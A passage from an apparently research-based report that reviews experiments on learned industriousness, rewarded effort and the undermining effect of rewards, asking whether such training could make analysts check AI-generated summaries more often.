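| One demanding and one undemanding experimenter | 75 | 102 |
| Three kinds of task | 93 | 103 |
| One kind of task, no practice essay | 85 | 110 |
| One kind of task, after a practice essay | 97 | 98 |
| Ferer's pupils, same difficulty in both sessions | 60 | 50 |

Ferer suspected that the folders were too abstract a cue, and with only about 25 pupils in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The practice essay row is at least as worrying for anyone hoping to train checking, because students who had just written one short essay showed no benefit from hard training on a single kind of task. A prior habit may outweigh a brief training session, and an analyst who has read hundreds of summaries has a much stronger habit than one practice essay could create. Longer and more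 varied training might overcome it, but these experiments didn't test that in adults.

### Other explanations of the same results

People may simply learn that hard work is rewarded. The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger that an animal given a high work requirement could learn a general rule that reward takes sustained activity. Eisenberger replied that the rats and children in the choice experiments already knew exactly how much reward each option gave, so they would have learned nothing new from such a rule. This is a good answer for those experiments, but a weaker one for the essays. Students who had found five differences per cartoon for one experimenter could reasonably guess that the same experimenter also wanted a longer essay. Eisenberger concedes that learned rules may contribute to the results.

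Success at hard tasks might also make people more confident. Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what a task requires, predicts that they will then attempt more. But confidence cannot easily explain why children chose to copy nonsense words, since all of them had already shown they could.

Practice can also make hard work easier. *Training Willpower* (Audiffren, André and Baumeister, 2022) distinguishes effort becoming less taxing as the brain works more efficiently from effort becoming more valued through pairing with high reward. The first change lowers c in the inequality for checking and the second raises w, but we can't tell which occurred by counting checks.

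Another possibility is that effort makes the reward more attractive. In *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, Zentall describes pigeons that pecked a key either once or 20 times before a pair of coloured keys appeared. Pecking the right colour brought the same food either way. When the pigeons could choose between the two right colours, 69% of the time they picked the one that had followed 20 pecks. Adults who clicked a mouse once or 20 times to see pairs of shapes showed a similar preference (65%), although most of them could not say which shapes had followed more clicks. Zentall attributes these preferences to the contrast effect.

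On this account, effort adds value to what follows it, such as a caught error, and must stay unpleasant for the effect to last. Eisenberger's theory implies instead that the work itself becomes less unpleasant. Both processes could occur. Zentall suggests that one attempt to repeat the pigeon result found only a weak preference because those birds had long worked for infrequent food, which may have made 20 pecks less unpleasant to them. That is close to what Eisenberger would expect.

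The best-developed rival explanation concerns frustration. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the negative emotion that arises when an expected reward is missing, reduced, delayed or out of reach. In Abram Amsel's theory, an animal that gets food only occasionally feels frustrated on the attempts that bring no food, but it keeps going and eventually eats, so frustration becomes a signal to continue. An analyst who had learned this would put up with the 97 checks in 100 that find nothing, but would not find checking any more pleasant.

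Two results favour Eisenberger's theory over Amsel's. According to Ferer, the rats that had gnawed their food through mesh ran faster on their first trial in the runway, before anything there could have frustrated them. In an experiment with children, practice at waiting for rewards made them more willing to wait but no more willing to work, while practice at hard tasks made them more willing to work but no more willing to wait. If the training had taught a general tolerance of frustration, each kind of practice should have helped with both. But Amsel's theory explains many findings about occasional reward that Eisenberger's does not attempt to cover, and both processes may contribute to persistence.

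A better test would tell trained and untrained adults that hard work no longer earns anything extra, then let them choose between easy and hard tasks at equal pay. If the trained group had learned only that effort earns more, their greater willingness to do hard tasks should disappear as soon as they believed the announcement. If they had come to value effort itself, they should still avoid the hard task less than the untrained group does, at least until unrewarded effort reduced that value. Both groups would also have to rate how the work felt.

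The training would have to reward effort and not only results. Many early experiments with people rewarded correct answers (performance-contingent reward), although one group had to work harder for them than another. *The pleasure of effort* describes newer studies that instead reward effort (effort-contingent reward), based on a bodily measure of how hard each person is working.

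## Do adults who are rewarded for effort later choose harder tasks?

In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) rewarded some adults for effort on a memory task. They then told everyone that the rewards were over and let people choose how hard their next task would be. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose slightly harder sums, but another team's experiment found less consistent signs of this effect. Neither team studied AI, so applying these results to checking AI output is conjecture.

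### Memory tasks for pay, then sums for nothing

The laboratory experiment had 121 participants, all students at a German university. They began with the N-back, the letter-matching task that Westbrook and colleagues also used. It took about 15 minutes and had 15 short blocks (five 1-back, five 2-back and five 3-back, in random order). After each block the screen showed how many cents they had won, but nobody told them what the amount depended on.

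For 63 of the participants, payment depended on the difficulty of the block and on how forcefully their heart contracted. A 1-back block paid 1 to 5 cents, a 2-back block 10 to 15 and a 3-back block 40 to 60. The researchers set the amount within each range by measuring the time between the electrical signal that sets off a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart. This interval gets shorter when the heart contracts more forcefully, and well over a hundred experiments support its use as a sign of mental effort. People whose interval shortened most, compared with a resting period, got the top of the range. Accuracy didn't affect payment as long as a person got at least half the answers right, which happened in 99.9% of blocks.

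For the other 58 participants, the computer drew both the range and the amount at random, so a 1-back block could pay 60 cents and a 3-back block one cent. Both groups could expect roughly 22 cents a block, but harder blocks paid more only in the trained group.

Everyone then did 50 additions of four numbers each, without pay or feedback. They chose a difficulty level from 1 to 5 for every five problems. At level 1 the numbers ran from 1 to 3, and at level 5 from 7 to 35. The trained group chose an average level of 3.10, and the other group 2.87.

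If training did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 3% of such experiments (p = 0.029). That figure adjusts for how good at maths the participants thought they were. Without the adjustment, p is 0.055, just above the customary cutoff of 0.05. The adjustment makes sense because confidence in maths affects which sums people pick. The researchers asked about confidence only after the sums, so training could have affected it, but the two groups' answers did not differ reliably. Even so, a result that depends on one reasonable decision about the analysis is weak evidence on its own.

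The trained group does not seem to have picked hard sums and then coasted. At any given level, the two groups were about equally accurate and their hearts responded about equally. Clay and colleagues also dropped seven people who suspected that the experimenter could watch them do the sums, since these people might have chosen hard ones to make a good impression. (They were right. The experimenter had told them otherwise, but could see a copy of their screen.)

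### How large is an effect of 0.22?

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment five times online, with 1,457 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They could not measure heartbeats online, so the trained group's pay depended only on the difficulty of each block. They registered the plan in advance for four of the five studies.

The table gives each study's effect size as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The last column, calculated for this report, gives each study's chance of a significant result (p below 0.05) if the true effect was 0.22, the average across all five studies.

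| Study | People | d | p | Chance of a significant result if d is really 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 | 38% |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 | 40% |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 69% |
| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 | |

Two significant results out of five is about what a real effect of this size would produce, since the last column adds up to an expected 2.3. The five estimates differ by no more than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from 0.12 to 0.33, so an effect of zero fits the data poorly. Clay and colleagues pooled every study they had run with this online method, so they left out no failures.

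An effect of 0.22 is small. It means that a randomly chosen trained person would choose harder sums than a randomly chosen untrained person about 56% of the time (confidence interval 53% to 59%), compared with 50% if training had no effect. If choices varied as much online as they did in the laboratory, training raised the average choice by about 0.15 of a level on the five-level scale.

Effects this small take many people to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual cutoff of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is approximately

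n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the cutoff and 0.84 from the 80%. With d = 0.22 this gives about 325 people per group, or 650 in all. None of the six experiments was that large. The researchers had planned the first four online studies on the assumption that d was 0.29, and the samples fell short even of that plan once they had excluded some participants.

The laboratory experiment's difference of 0.23 levels corresponds to a d of about 0.34, but the experiment had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22. Studies that small usually reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the online figure is the better estimate.

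The effect also lasted through all 50 sums. Both groups tended to choose harder levels at first and easier ones later, and online, the trained group dropped back less. But people did the sums straight after the training, and Clay and colleagues did not test anyone again on a later day.

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication, and related findings have not always held up. *Cognitive capacity limitations and Need for Cognition differentially predict reward-induced cognitive effort*, an entry in the replication record kept by the open-science group FORRT, covers a 2018 study by Sandra and Otto on who works harder when offered a reward. It lists one attempt to repeat the study with new participants, which failed in 2025.

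### Did the training reward effort or difficulty?

Clay and colleagues note that participants may have learned to associate reward with demanding tasks rather than with effort. If so, they would have kept choosing demanding tasks out of something like habit, even though they knew the pay had stopped. The researchers think such short training is unlikely to create a habit, but they cannot rule out a short-lived bias toward demanding tasks.

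The payment scheme makes this explanation hard to dismiss. In the laboratory, someone who made fairly little effort during a 3-back block still earned 40 cents, while someone who worked hard on a 1-back block earned at most 5 cents. Online, pay did not depend on effort. Difficulty was also only loosely related to effort. Harder blocks made people's hearts work harder on average, but difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the heart measure.

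One result seems to favour effort. Among the trained students, those whose hearts had responded more strongly to the same memory blocks later tended to choose harder sums (a correlation of 0.26), while the comparison group showed no such link. However, the two groups' correlations did not differ significantly (p = 0.19), so this is only a hint.

Learning to pick whatever looks demanding is different from learning to value hard work itself, and the difference matters for checking AI output. Someone who has learned to pick whatever looks demanding would choose the harder of two labelled sets of sums. But a fluent one-page summary doesn't look demanding, and there is no harder option on the page to choose. An analyst who had come to value hard work itself might seek it out by reading the notes to the report.

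The comparison group earned as much for easy blocks as for hard ones, and according to Eisenberger's theory, rewarding low effort makes high effort less attractive. Part of the gap could therefore come from the comparison group becoming less willing to work hard. A third group that did the memory task without pay would have shown how much of the gap came from the change in each group.

The online studies also have a weakness in their exclusion rule, which Clay and colleagues do not discuss. To remove people who weren't trying, they kept only those who had won at least 200 cents in the memory task. In the trained group, anyone who passed every block earned at least 255 cents, so the rule removed people who kept failing, and failing the 3-back blocks lost them the most money. In the comparison group, luck could keep in someone who failed every 3-back block or exclude someone who passed every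 block. The rule may therefore have left the trained group with slightly more people who are good at hard mental work. The final groups were similar in size (745 trained and 712 untrained) and equally accurate on sums of the same level, so any distortion is probably minor, but the effect is small enough for a minor distortion to matter.

Fifteen minutes is also very little time to learn to value effort, since adults already have decades of experience of what effort brings. *Breaking Procrastination Down*, a study of ways to help people get on with tasks they put off, suggests how such brief rewards might work. Feedback after each completed step made effort feel more rewarding, although people didn't report working any harder. The researchers think the feedback revived links between effort and reward that people had formed long before, rather than creating new ones. If the same happened in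 Clay's experiments, the effect might fade soon after the session, and a tool would have to keep reviving it.

### What happens on the same task once the rewards stop?

The sums tested far transfer, because people earned rewards on one task and made their choices on another. Clay and colleagues chose this design because paying people for a task can reduce their interest in it once the pay stops, so a greater willingness to work hard might be easier to see on a different task. Eisenberger's theory, however, predicts the strongest carry-over when the new situation most resembles the old one.

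Hause Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding adults for effort leads them to choose harder tasks later. According to Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, the experiment found limited evidence that people rewarded for effort kept choosing harder tasks after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that they also chose harder work in an unrelated task that had never offered rewards.

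Brooker and Lo Iacono reproduced the main claims for all eight hypotheses and found only small typing and rounding errors in the reported intervals. Lin and colleagues had used Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state beforehand how plausible they consider effects of different sizes, then update that judgement with the data. Brooker and Lo Iacono changed these starting assumptions and ran the calculations for longer, and the conclusions stayed the same. A computing mistake or a convenient assumption is therefore unlikely to have produced the findings. The reanalysis included no new participants, so it cannot show whether other people would behave the same way.

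Clay's results and Lin's may not conflict. As the table of online studies shows, an effect of 0.22 would often look limited or mixed in a single experiment unless the experiment was very large. Still, if rewarding effort strongly changed people's preferences, the change should have been clear on the very task for which they had earned the rewards. In May 2026, researchers at the Association for Psychological Science symposium *Exercising Physical and Mental Effort* (2026) were still discussing when one kind of effort affects another. The programme included a talk by Inzlicht and Lin.

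### Does longer practice do more?

If fifteen minutes has a small effect, weeks might have a larger one, as Audiffren and colleagues expect. In their account, the more practice people have had at effortful tasks, the more benefit they expect from any activity that takes mental control.

In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 62 students to either eight weeks of intense jump training, with three sessions a week of about 15 minutes each, or their usual routine. The jumpers attended 92% of the sessions and averaged 92% of their maximum heart rate during them. Before and after the eight weeks, all the students rode an exercise bike, first at three fixed intensities and then for ten minutes at whatever intensity they chose. While riding, they rated how much they liked exerting themselves at that moment, from −5 to +5.

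The jumpers' average rating during the free ride was 2.11 before the training and 2.21 after it, while the comparison group's went from 1.21 to 1.13. The jumpers liked exertion more from the start, so the training can't explain that difference, and the gap barely changed. They also didn't choose to pedal harder afterwards. The data were between seven and nine times more likely if training had no effect on liking or chosen intensity than if it had one.

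The result counts less against learned industriousness than it might seem, because the theory requires a reward to follow the effort. Stähler and colleagues added no reward, partly to avoid interfering with other research on the same students. They hoped that getting fitter would be reward enough, but the students improved only at jumping, not in general fitness. The study was also too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one in Clay's online experiments. People liked the most intense cycling least, so very hard training may be a poor way to teach anyone to like effort.

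Gentler training may work better. Stähler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bernacer and colleagues, in which inactive people did three months of light exercise and afterwards gave effort less weight when deciding what to do. Practice may simply have made exercise easier, lowering c rather than raising w. Similarly, after a few months of looking up debt figures, an analyst would know where companies hide them and might need five minutes instead of fifteen.

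The jump study also suggests a warning for designers of AI tools, though only by analogy. A tool that makes people check more often, with nothing pleasant following the checks, resembles eight weeks of jumping with little benefit. The students' liking for effort did not increase, although it is mildly reassuring that it did not fall either.

### Do people value effort in general, or particular kinds of it?

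If the theory of learned industriousness is right, a taste for effort should spread from one activity to others. Wolff, Stähler and colleagues (2024), in *On the specifics of valuing effort*, found that people's existing tastes for effort are quite specific. They asked 299 online workers to choose repeatedly between imaginary combinations of physical and mental effort, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Preferences differed markedly. People with a high need for cognition tended to choose a lot of mental effort, and those who said they enjoyed physical effort tended to choose that.

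Among 300 German pupils, aged about 15 on average, those who valued mental effort had better marks in maths but not in sport, and they found maths less boring. Those who valued physical effort had better marks in sport but not in maths, and they found sport less boring. These are only correlations, and pupils may come to enjoy thinking because they do well at maths. Enjoyment that comes from success would be little help with checks that find no errors.

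Experiments that tried to transfer effort between mental and physical tasks have also had little success. Wolff and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bustamante and colleagues, in which training in mental effort did not make people persist longer at a physical task. These results count against Eisenberger's assumption that all hard work feels much the same, since the people in these studies evidently treat running and arithmetic as different kinds of effort.

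Checking a summary is mental work, as were the memory task and the sums, so moving from one to another would not cross that boundary. But there may be different kinds of mental effort, since many people enjoy crosswords but hate doing their tax returns. Need for cognition is defined as a single trait, the enjoyment of thinking, so Wolff's method could not show whether someone who likes mental arithmetic also likes searching through footnotes.

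### How likely is transfer to checking AI output?

None of the experiments in this section used checking, or anything much like it, as the trained task or the test. The closest was Clay's, which went from memory blocks to sums. That was a small change, since both were computer tasks with quick, repeated trials, done one after the other in the same session.

Choosing more effort was also easier in Clay and colleagues' study than it is for the analyst. Everyone did 50 sums, so a harder level took more concentration but didn't add more sums. Even the easiest level involved arithmetic, whereas the analyst can skip the check altogether, save fifteen minutes and hand in the memo before noon. A slight taste for effort might lead someone to choose level 3 over level 2 but still be far too weak to make them check the output when they face a deadline.

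Suppose 30 in 100 analysts would check a given summary, and that their willingness to check follows a bell curve. If the effect carried over at full strength, training would shift everyone by 0.22 standard deviations and raise the number to roughly 38. If half of the effect carried over, the number would rise to roughly 34. Where only 10 in 100 would check without training, the full effect would raise the number to roughly 14. Gains like these could be worthwhile for a bank or hospital with thousands of staff, but most people who skipped checks before the training would still skip them.

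The effect is unlikely to carry over fully to checking AI output, because Lin's results on unrelated tasks were mixed, the two tasks in Clay's experiments were similar, and there was no test on a later day. A single short session of paid effort on another task would probably raise checking by a few percentage points at most, and quite possibly not at all.

A tool could reward people directly for checking AI output, and could do so for months, so it would depend on near transfer rather than far transfer. The evidence on near transfer in adults is the limited result in Lin's experiment and Clay's reason for avoiding such a test. People would most probably check more while the rewards last, then return most of the way to their earlier level. Months of rewarded practice might have a more lasting effect, but none of these studies tried that with adults and mental work.

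The closest work on AI rewards people for a different behaviour, taking less help. People rely less on reminders when using one earns them fewer points than remembering unaided. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) extends this finding to learners with an AI assistant, who get fewer points the more help they take. The hypothesis is that they will ask for the answer less often and do better on a later test without the assistant. Learners choose how much help to take while the points still count, so a reduction in help would show only that the incentive works. To test whether learners had come to value the effort, the researchers would need to let them keep the assistant after the points ended and count how often they still worked things out for themselves.

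A study of checking would have to be large. If Clay's effect were half as large for summaries as for sums, d would be 0.11, and the study would need about 1,300 people in each group, because halving an effect quadruples the required sample. A company with millions of users could run it in a week, but a university laboratory that tested 60 people per group would almost certainly miss the effect even if it were real.

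## Does rewarded effort become enjoyable, and can rewards backfire?

A study that large could count every check its users made, but a higher count would not mean that they enjoyed checking. The count might even fall after a reward ended, since many experiments have found that people rewarded for an activity they already liked did less of it once the reward stopped. None of this research involved AI, so applying it to checking AI output is conjecture.

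### Wanting and liking

Wanting is being drawn to something, and liking is feeling pleasure in it. They usually go together, but the brain handles them partly separately. Dopamine drives much of wanting, while liking depends more on the brain's own opioids, acting in a few small regions. Under some conditions, people can come to want things that are unpleasant or even painful. Someone who picks up their phone forty times a day and is bored each time wants it more than they like it. For the analyst, wanting affects whether they open the notes to the company report, and liking is how pleasant they find the next fifteen minutes.

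Experiments that let people choose between tasks measure, at best, what people want to do, which may differ from what they enjoy. In the laboratory experiment by Clay and colleagues, the trained students chose slightly harder sums, but perhaps only because they liked to think of themselves as people who take on challenges. The experiment's closest measure of enjoyment was a questionnaire on achievement motivation, with items such as "I enjoy situations in which I can make use of my abilities." The trained group averaged 3.18 and the comparison group 2.90 (p < 0.001, adjusted for confidence in maths), a clearer difference than in their choices. However, the students answered after doing the sums, and those who had just picked hard ones may have described themselves to match. The items are also about challenges in general, not how the sums felt.

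### Did hard sums make anyone smile?

In *The pleasure of effort* (2025), Kraus and colleagues looked more directly at whether people came to like effort. The team included several of the researchers behind Clay's experiments, and the training was similar. The 194 people in the final sample did 20 blocks of the N-back memory task, from the 1-back to the 4-back, and saw after each block how much money they had won. The trained group was paid only according to the heart measure from Clay's laboratory experiment, earning one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which the interval shortened. A hard block paid more only if the person's heart responded more strongly to it. It was unclear whether Clay's training had rewarded effort or only difficulty, and this design removes most of that doubt. Each member of the yoked control group received the same amounts as an earlier trained participant, but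 in an order unrelated to their own effort.

Everyone then did 40 unpaid additions, 20 easy and 20 hard, without choosing the level. Before each block of five, they rated how much they wanted to solve problems of that level. After each sum, they looked at a blank screen for seven seconds, then rated how much they had liked the effort of solving it. They never learned whether their answers were right. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile and the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown.

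| Stage | Smiling muscle | Frowning muscle | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sums | No difference between groups | No difference | Wanting: no difference |
| During each sum | No difference | No difference | Not asked |
| After each sum | More active in the trained group, especially after hard sums | No difference | Liking: no difference |

After hard sums, the trained group's smiling muscle was about 12 points more active than the control group's, on a scale where 100 is each person's level at the start of the trial. After easy sums, the gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The gap was significantly larger after hard sums than after easy ones (p = 0.024), as Kraus and colleagues had predicted. They concluded that effort can itself become rewarding and cause pleasure.

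That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The team had registered in advance that the effect might appear in either muscle, before, during or after the effort, so it had six chances to find one. The p-value of 0.024 is not corrected for this, and a standard correction for six tests would raise it to about 0.15. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that the trained group's smiling muscle was more active after sums in general. Its p-value of 0.003 would rise only to about 0.02.

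Kraus and colleagues also excluded more people from the trained group (11) than from the control group (three), a larger gap than chance would usually produce (p = 0.026). Five of the 11 had bad or lost contact with the heart electrodes, and nobody in the control group did. The team suggests that this was bad luck, but lost signals may instead have caused more trouble in the trained group, because the computer needed the readings to work out the pay. Either way, a loose electrode probably has little to do with whether someone enjoys arithmetic, so the exclusions are a smaller worry than the number of tests.

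The contrast effect would instead explain the smiles as relief at stopping. Kraus and colleagues reply that people who smiled out of relief should have disliked the sums more, whereas in the trained group more smiling after hard sums went with more liking. But their statistics show only that trained participants whose smiling muscle was more active on average tended to rate hard sums higher. To support their reply, they would have to show that the same person smiled more after the particular sums they liked, and there was no reliable sign of this (p = 0.129). Participants also rated the sums after the seven-second pause, so any relief could have made a hard sum seem more likeable in retrospect.

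The same data provide a better argument against the contrast explanation. Both groups did the same sums, with similar heart responses and equal accuracy. Relief could explain the difference in smiling only if the trained group found the sums more unpleasant than the control group did, and neither the ratings nor the activity of the frowning muscle showed any sign of that. Relief may explain some of the smiling in both groups, but it does not easily explain the difference.

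The lack of any difference in rated liking is harder to dismiss. Researchers measure facial muscle activity partly because people may have reactions too faint to notice or report. But an analyst who still described checking as a chore would not have come to like it in the sense that matters here, even if their cheek muscle twitched after each check.

These results are mixed for checking. Kraus and colleagues point out that the money always came after the work during training, so participants may have learned to value having worked hard rather than working hard. The trained group showed no more wanting before the sums, which is when the analyst decides whether to open the notes. But the reaction did not depend on success. Participants got no feedback, and the smiling muscle was no more active after correct answers than after wrong ones. A similar reaction to checking could therefore persist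 through the many checks that find no error.

### Praise for getting on with it

The other recent experiment found almost the reverse pattern. Ratings were higher, but the study included no physical measurements. In *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), Garg and Schooler asked 238 American adults to name a job they had been putting off, such as a household chore or paperwork, and to work on it for 15 minutes. One group just worked. Another recalled the satisfaction of crossing items off a list, split the job into three to five steps and did them in order. A third group did the same and also saw a short message after each step, such as "You did it! Nice going!"

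People who saw the praise messages rated their enjoyment of the effort at 5.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those who only had steps and 4.67 for those who simply worked. Only the difference between 5.39 and 4.67 was significant. The praised group also wanted to continue more than the steps-only group when the survey interrupted them halfway (7.43 against 6.49). All three groups reported about the same effort, and their mood and dislike of the job changed by similar amounts.

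In the inequality for checking, this looks like a rise in w, the value of the effort itself, without a fall in c, its cost. The job stayed as unpleasant as before, but working on it felt more worthwhile. If that is right, a tool might make checking footnotes feel more worthwhile without making it less dull.

However, the study is weak evidence for several reasons. Participants picked one of three studies that were open at the same time, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. Garg and Schooler did not register their analysis in advance. The groups did not differ significantly on the three-item measure of how people valued effort (p = 0.075). Praise had a significant advantage over steps alone only after they removed the item on how much effort people had made (p = 0.031). Removing it was reasonable because it does not measure enjoyment, but it was one of several possible choices.

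Participants also rated their enjoyment straight after the last congratulations, so the study measured how effort feels while rewards are arriving. Kraus and colleagues took their ratings after the rewards had stopped and found no difference. Both results could be right, because praise may make effort more enjoyable while it lasts but leave behind little that people notice. The objection psychologists have pressed hardest against rewards is more serious. They argue that stopping rewards can leave people less interested than they were at the start.

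### The children who stopped drawing

In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett selected 51 preschool children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for making some drawings. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, but no certificates were offered. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free play drawing, compared with 17% for those who had got nothing and 18% for those who had got a surprise.

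Lepper and his colleagues explained this as overjustification. A child who draws for a certificate concludes that the certificate was the reason for drawing and discounts their own enjoyment. A surprise certificate comes too late to be the reason. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory gives a slightly different account, in which people enjoy activities that make them feel competent and in charge of what they do. A promised prize makes them feel controlled. Praise mostly makes them feel competent, as long as it tells them something about their work and does not pressure them.

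Both explanations apply to checking. An analyst who checks figures out of professional pride and then starts earning points for it could come to see checking as something people do for points.

### How often do rewards do harm?

Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), called the harm from rewards close to a myth. They relied on a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and David Pierce of 96 experiments comparing rewarded people with unrewarded ones. Eisenberger had an obvious interest in the answer, because his theory of learned industriousness depends on reward. Deci, Koestner and Ryan, in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), combined 128 experiments and found much more harm.

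The table shows how each kind of reward affected how long people kept up the activity in their free time after the rewards had stopped. Effects are in d, as in Clay's experiments, and a negative value means that rewarded people did less. The experiments are grouped slightly differently in the two reviews, so the rows match only roughly.

| Kind of reward | Eisenberger and Cameron | Deci, Koestner and Ryan |
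|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.38 | +0.33 |
| Money or prizes that came as a surprise | +0.01 (not reliable) | No reliable effect |
| Money or prizes promised for taking part | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Money or prizes promised for finishing the task | −0.12 (not reliable) | −0.36 |
| Money or prizes promised for doing well | −0.13 (not reliable) | −0.28 |

The reviews agree on more than their tone suggests. Both found that praise increased the time people spent on the activity, that surprise rewards did no harm, and that promising a reward just for taking part reduced that time. They disagree about the last two rows, which cover rewards for finishing a task and for doing well. Eisenberger and Cameron treated those effects as absent, but they had only eight experiments for each. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.32 to +0.08 for finishing a task and from −0.34 to +0.06 for doing well. Both intervals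 include a harm about as large as the one Eisenberger and Cameron accepted for taking part, so their data do not show that such rewards are safe.

Rewards do less harm to people's reported interest in an activity than to how much they do it in their free time. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that rewards for taking part lowered rated interest by 0.15, and rewards for finishing lowered it by 0.17. Eisenberger and Cameron found no reliable drop in ratings for any kind of reward, and a small rise (0.19) when the reward depended on doing well. If free-time activity reflects wanting and ratings reflect liking, promised rewards reduce wanting more than liking.

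The argument continued. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999), in *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, accused Eisenberger and his allies of abandoning or failing to defend many of their earlier claims. They also dismissed a new analysis of people's sense of self-determination, saying it confused feeling in control of results with feeling that one's actions are one's own. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, told teachers that the 1994 meta-analysis was seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reanalysed the experiments, separating interesting activities from dull ones. They did find harm on interesting activities when people expected the rewards and the rewards had little to do with how well they performed, but on dull activities rewards increased the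 time people spent.

Deci and his colleagues accept that rewards do not undermine interest in dull activities, since there is little interest to lose. This agreement matters more for checking AI output than any single effect size, because most people would find matching a debt figure to a footnote dull.

### One session or many

Eisenberger and Cameron also argued that some of the harm is temporary. Researchers typically reward people once and test them soon afterwards. A child who has just drawn a lot to earn a prize may have had enough of drawing (satiation). People are also disappointed when a reward they have come to expect suddenly disappears, and for a while they do less than before it was introduced. Satiation cannot explain the felt-tip pen result, because at least a week passed before the test, but disappointment might.

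Experiments that repeat the rewards and the tests are a better guide to how a tool would affect people over months. Eisenberger and Cameron describe four that compared the same people before and after many rewarded sessions, and none found a lasting drop in interest. However, interest can change over time for other reasons, and these experiments had no unrewarded group to show whether it had.

Two further studies with a comparison group had conflicting results. In 1976, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper rewarded some children for working on their two favourite maths activities and others for working on their two least favourite. Only the second group later spent less time on the activities they had been rewarded for, the opposite of what we would expect from overjustification. The result is hard to interpret because the comparison group was also rewarded, for working on all four activities. Mynatt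 and colleagues repeated the study in 1978 with an unrewarded comparison group and found no loss of interest in either kind of activity. This is encouraging, but a few small studies of children can't rule out a modest loss of interest in adults.

### Why checking is exposed to the problem

Clay's and Kraus's teams avoided the problem by rewarding people on one task and testing them on another. A tool that rewards checking can't do this, because it is meant to sustain the same activity it rewards.

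Learned industriousness predicts that months of rewarded checking would raise w, while overjustification predicts that they would lower it. The experiments on adults can't settle which effect would be larger because their comparison groups were also paid, at random in the studies by Clay and Kraus and for results in the study by Lin. A loss of interest that was equal in both groups would therefore not have shown up in any of these experiments.

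The estimated loss from promising people money for taking part is 0.40, larger than the gain of 0.22 that Clay's online experiments suggested, which gives some reason for concern. In the earlier example, where 30 in 100 analysts would check a summary without training, the full gain would raise the number to 38, and the full loss would lower it to 18. But the loss was estimated from activities that people enjoyed, and it would probably be much smaller for analysts who find checking tedious.

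The people most at risk are the few who already value checking. An analyst with w at 0.8 checks whenever the chance of error is above 3.3%. If paying for checks and then stopping lowered w to 0.5, that threshold would rise to 8.3%, and at an error rate of 5% the analyst would stop checking. A colleague who started with w at zero would have no such value to lose. A company that rewarded everyone could therefore get a few more checks from its reluctant staff while its most reliable checkers stopped checking, and this might not show in the total number of checks.

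The dispute also makes it harder to decide what to reward. Eisenberger's theory favours rewarding effort, but the most damaging rewards in both reviews are those that people get for taking part, however well they do. Taking part differs from effort, since someone can skim the notes without working hard. But a tool can rarely tell careful reading from slow scrolling, so points for effort could easily become points for opening the document.

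Rewarding the analyst only for the errors they catch would avoid this, and performance-contingent rewards did the least harm of the promised rewards in the 1999 review. But the analyst would earn nothing for the 97 in 100 checks that find no error, which are the checks where the value of the effort itself matters most.

Surprise rewards don't appear to backfire in the experiments, but they don't stay surprising over hundreds of checks. Praise has the best record in both reviews, and Garg and Schooler's messages cost almost nothing, but their participants saw at most five in a single sitting. An analyst who has read "Nice going!" 400 times, mostly after finding nothing wrong, may no longer take it as information about their work.

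## What does ordinary use of AI teach people about effort?

A tool that praised people for checking would have to counteract what they learn from the rest of their AI use. When the analyst types one line and gets back a good summary of a 90-page report, the analyst receives a large reward for very little effort, and this may happen twenty times a day. If Eisenberger is right that rewarding easy work makes hard work less attractive, ordinary AI use could lower w, the value of the effort itself, more often than any training session raises it. If w fell from 0 to −0.5, the analyst (with the same invented values as before) would check only when the chance of error exceeded 25%, instead of 16.7%.

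Any theory predicts that people do less while an AI does the work for them. The hypothesis from learned industriousness also implies that they will make less effort after the AI is gone, even on tasks it never helped with. Experiments have begun to test the first part of that prediction, that effort falls once the AI is gone.

### Giving up sooner once the assistant is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The other group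 worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on right answers. The table shows how many of the final three problems people skipped in each experiment.

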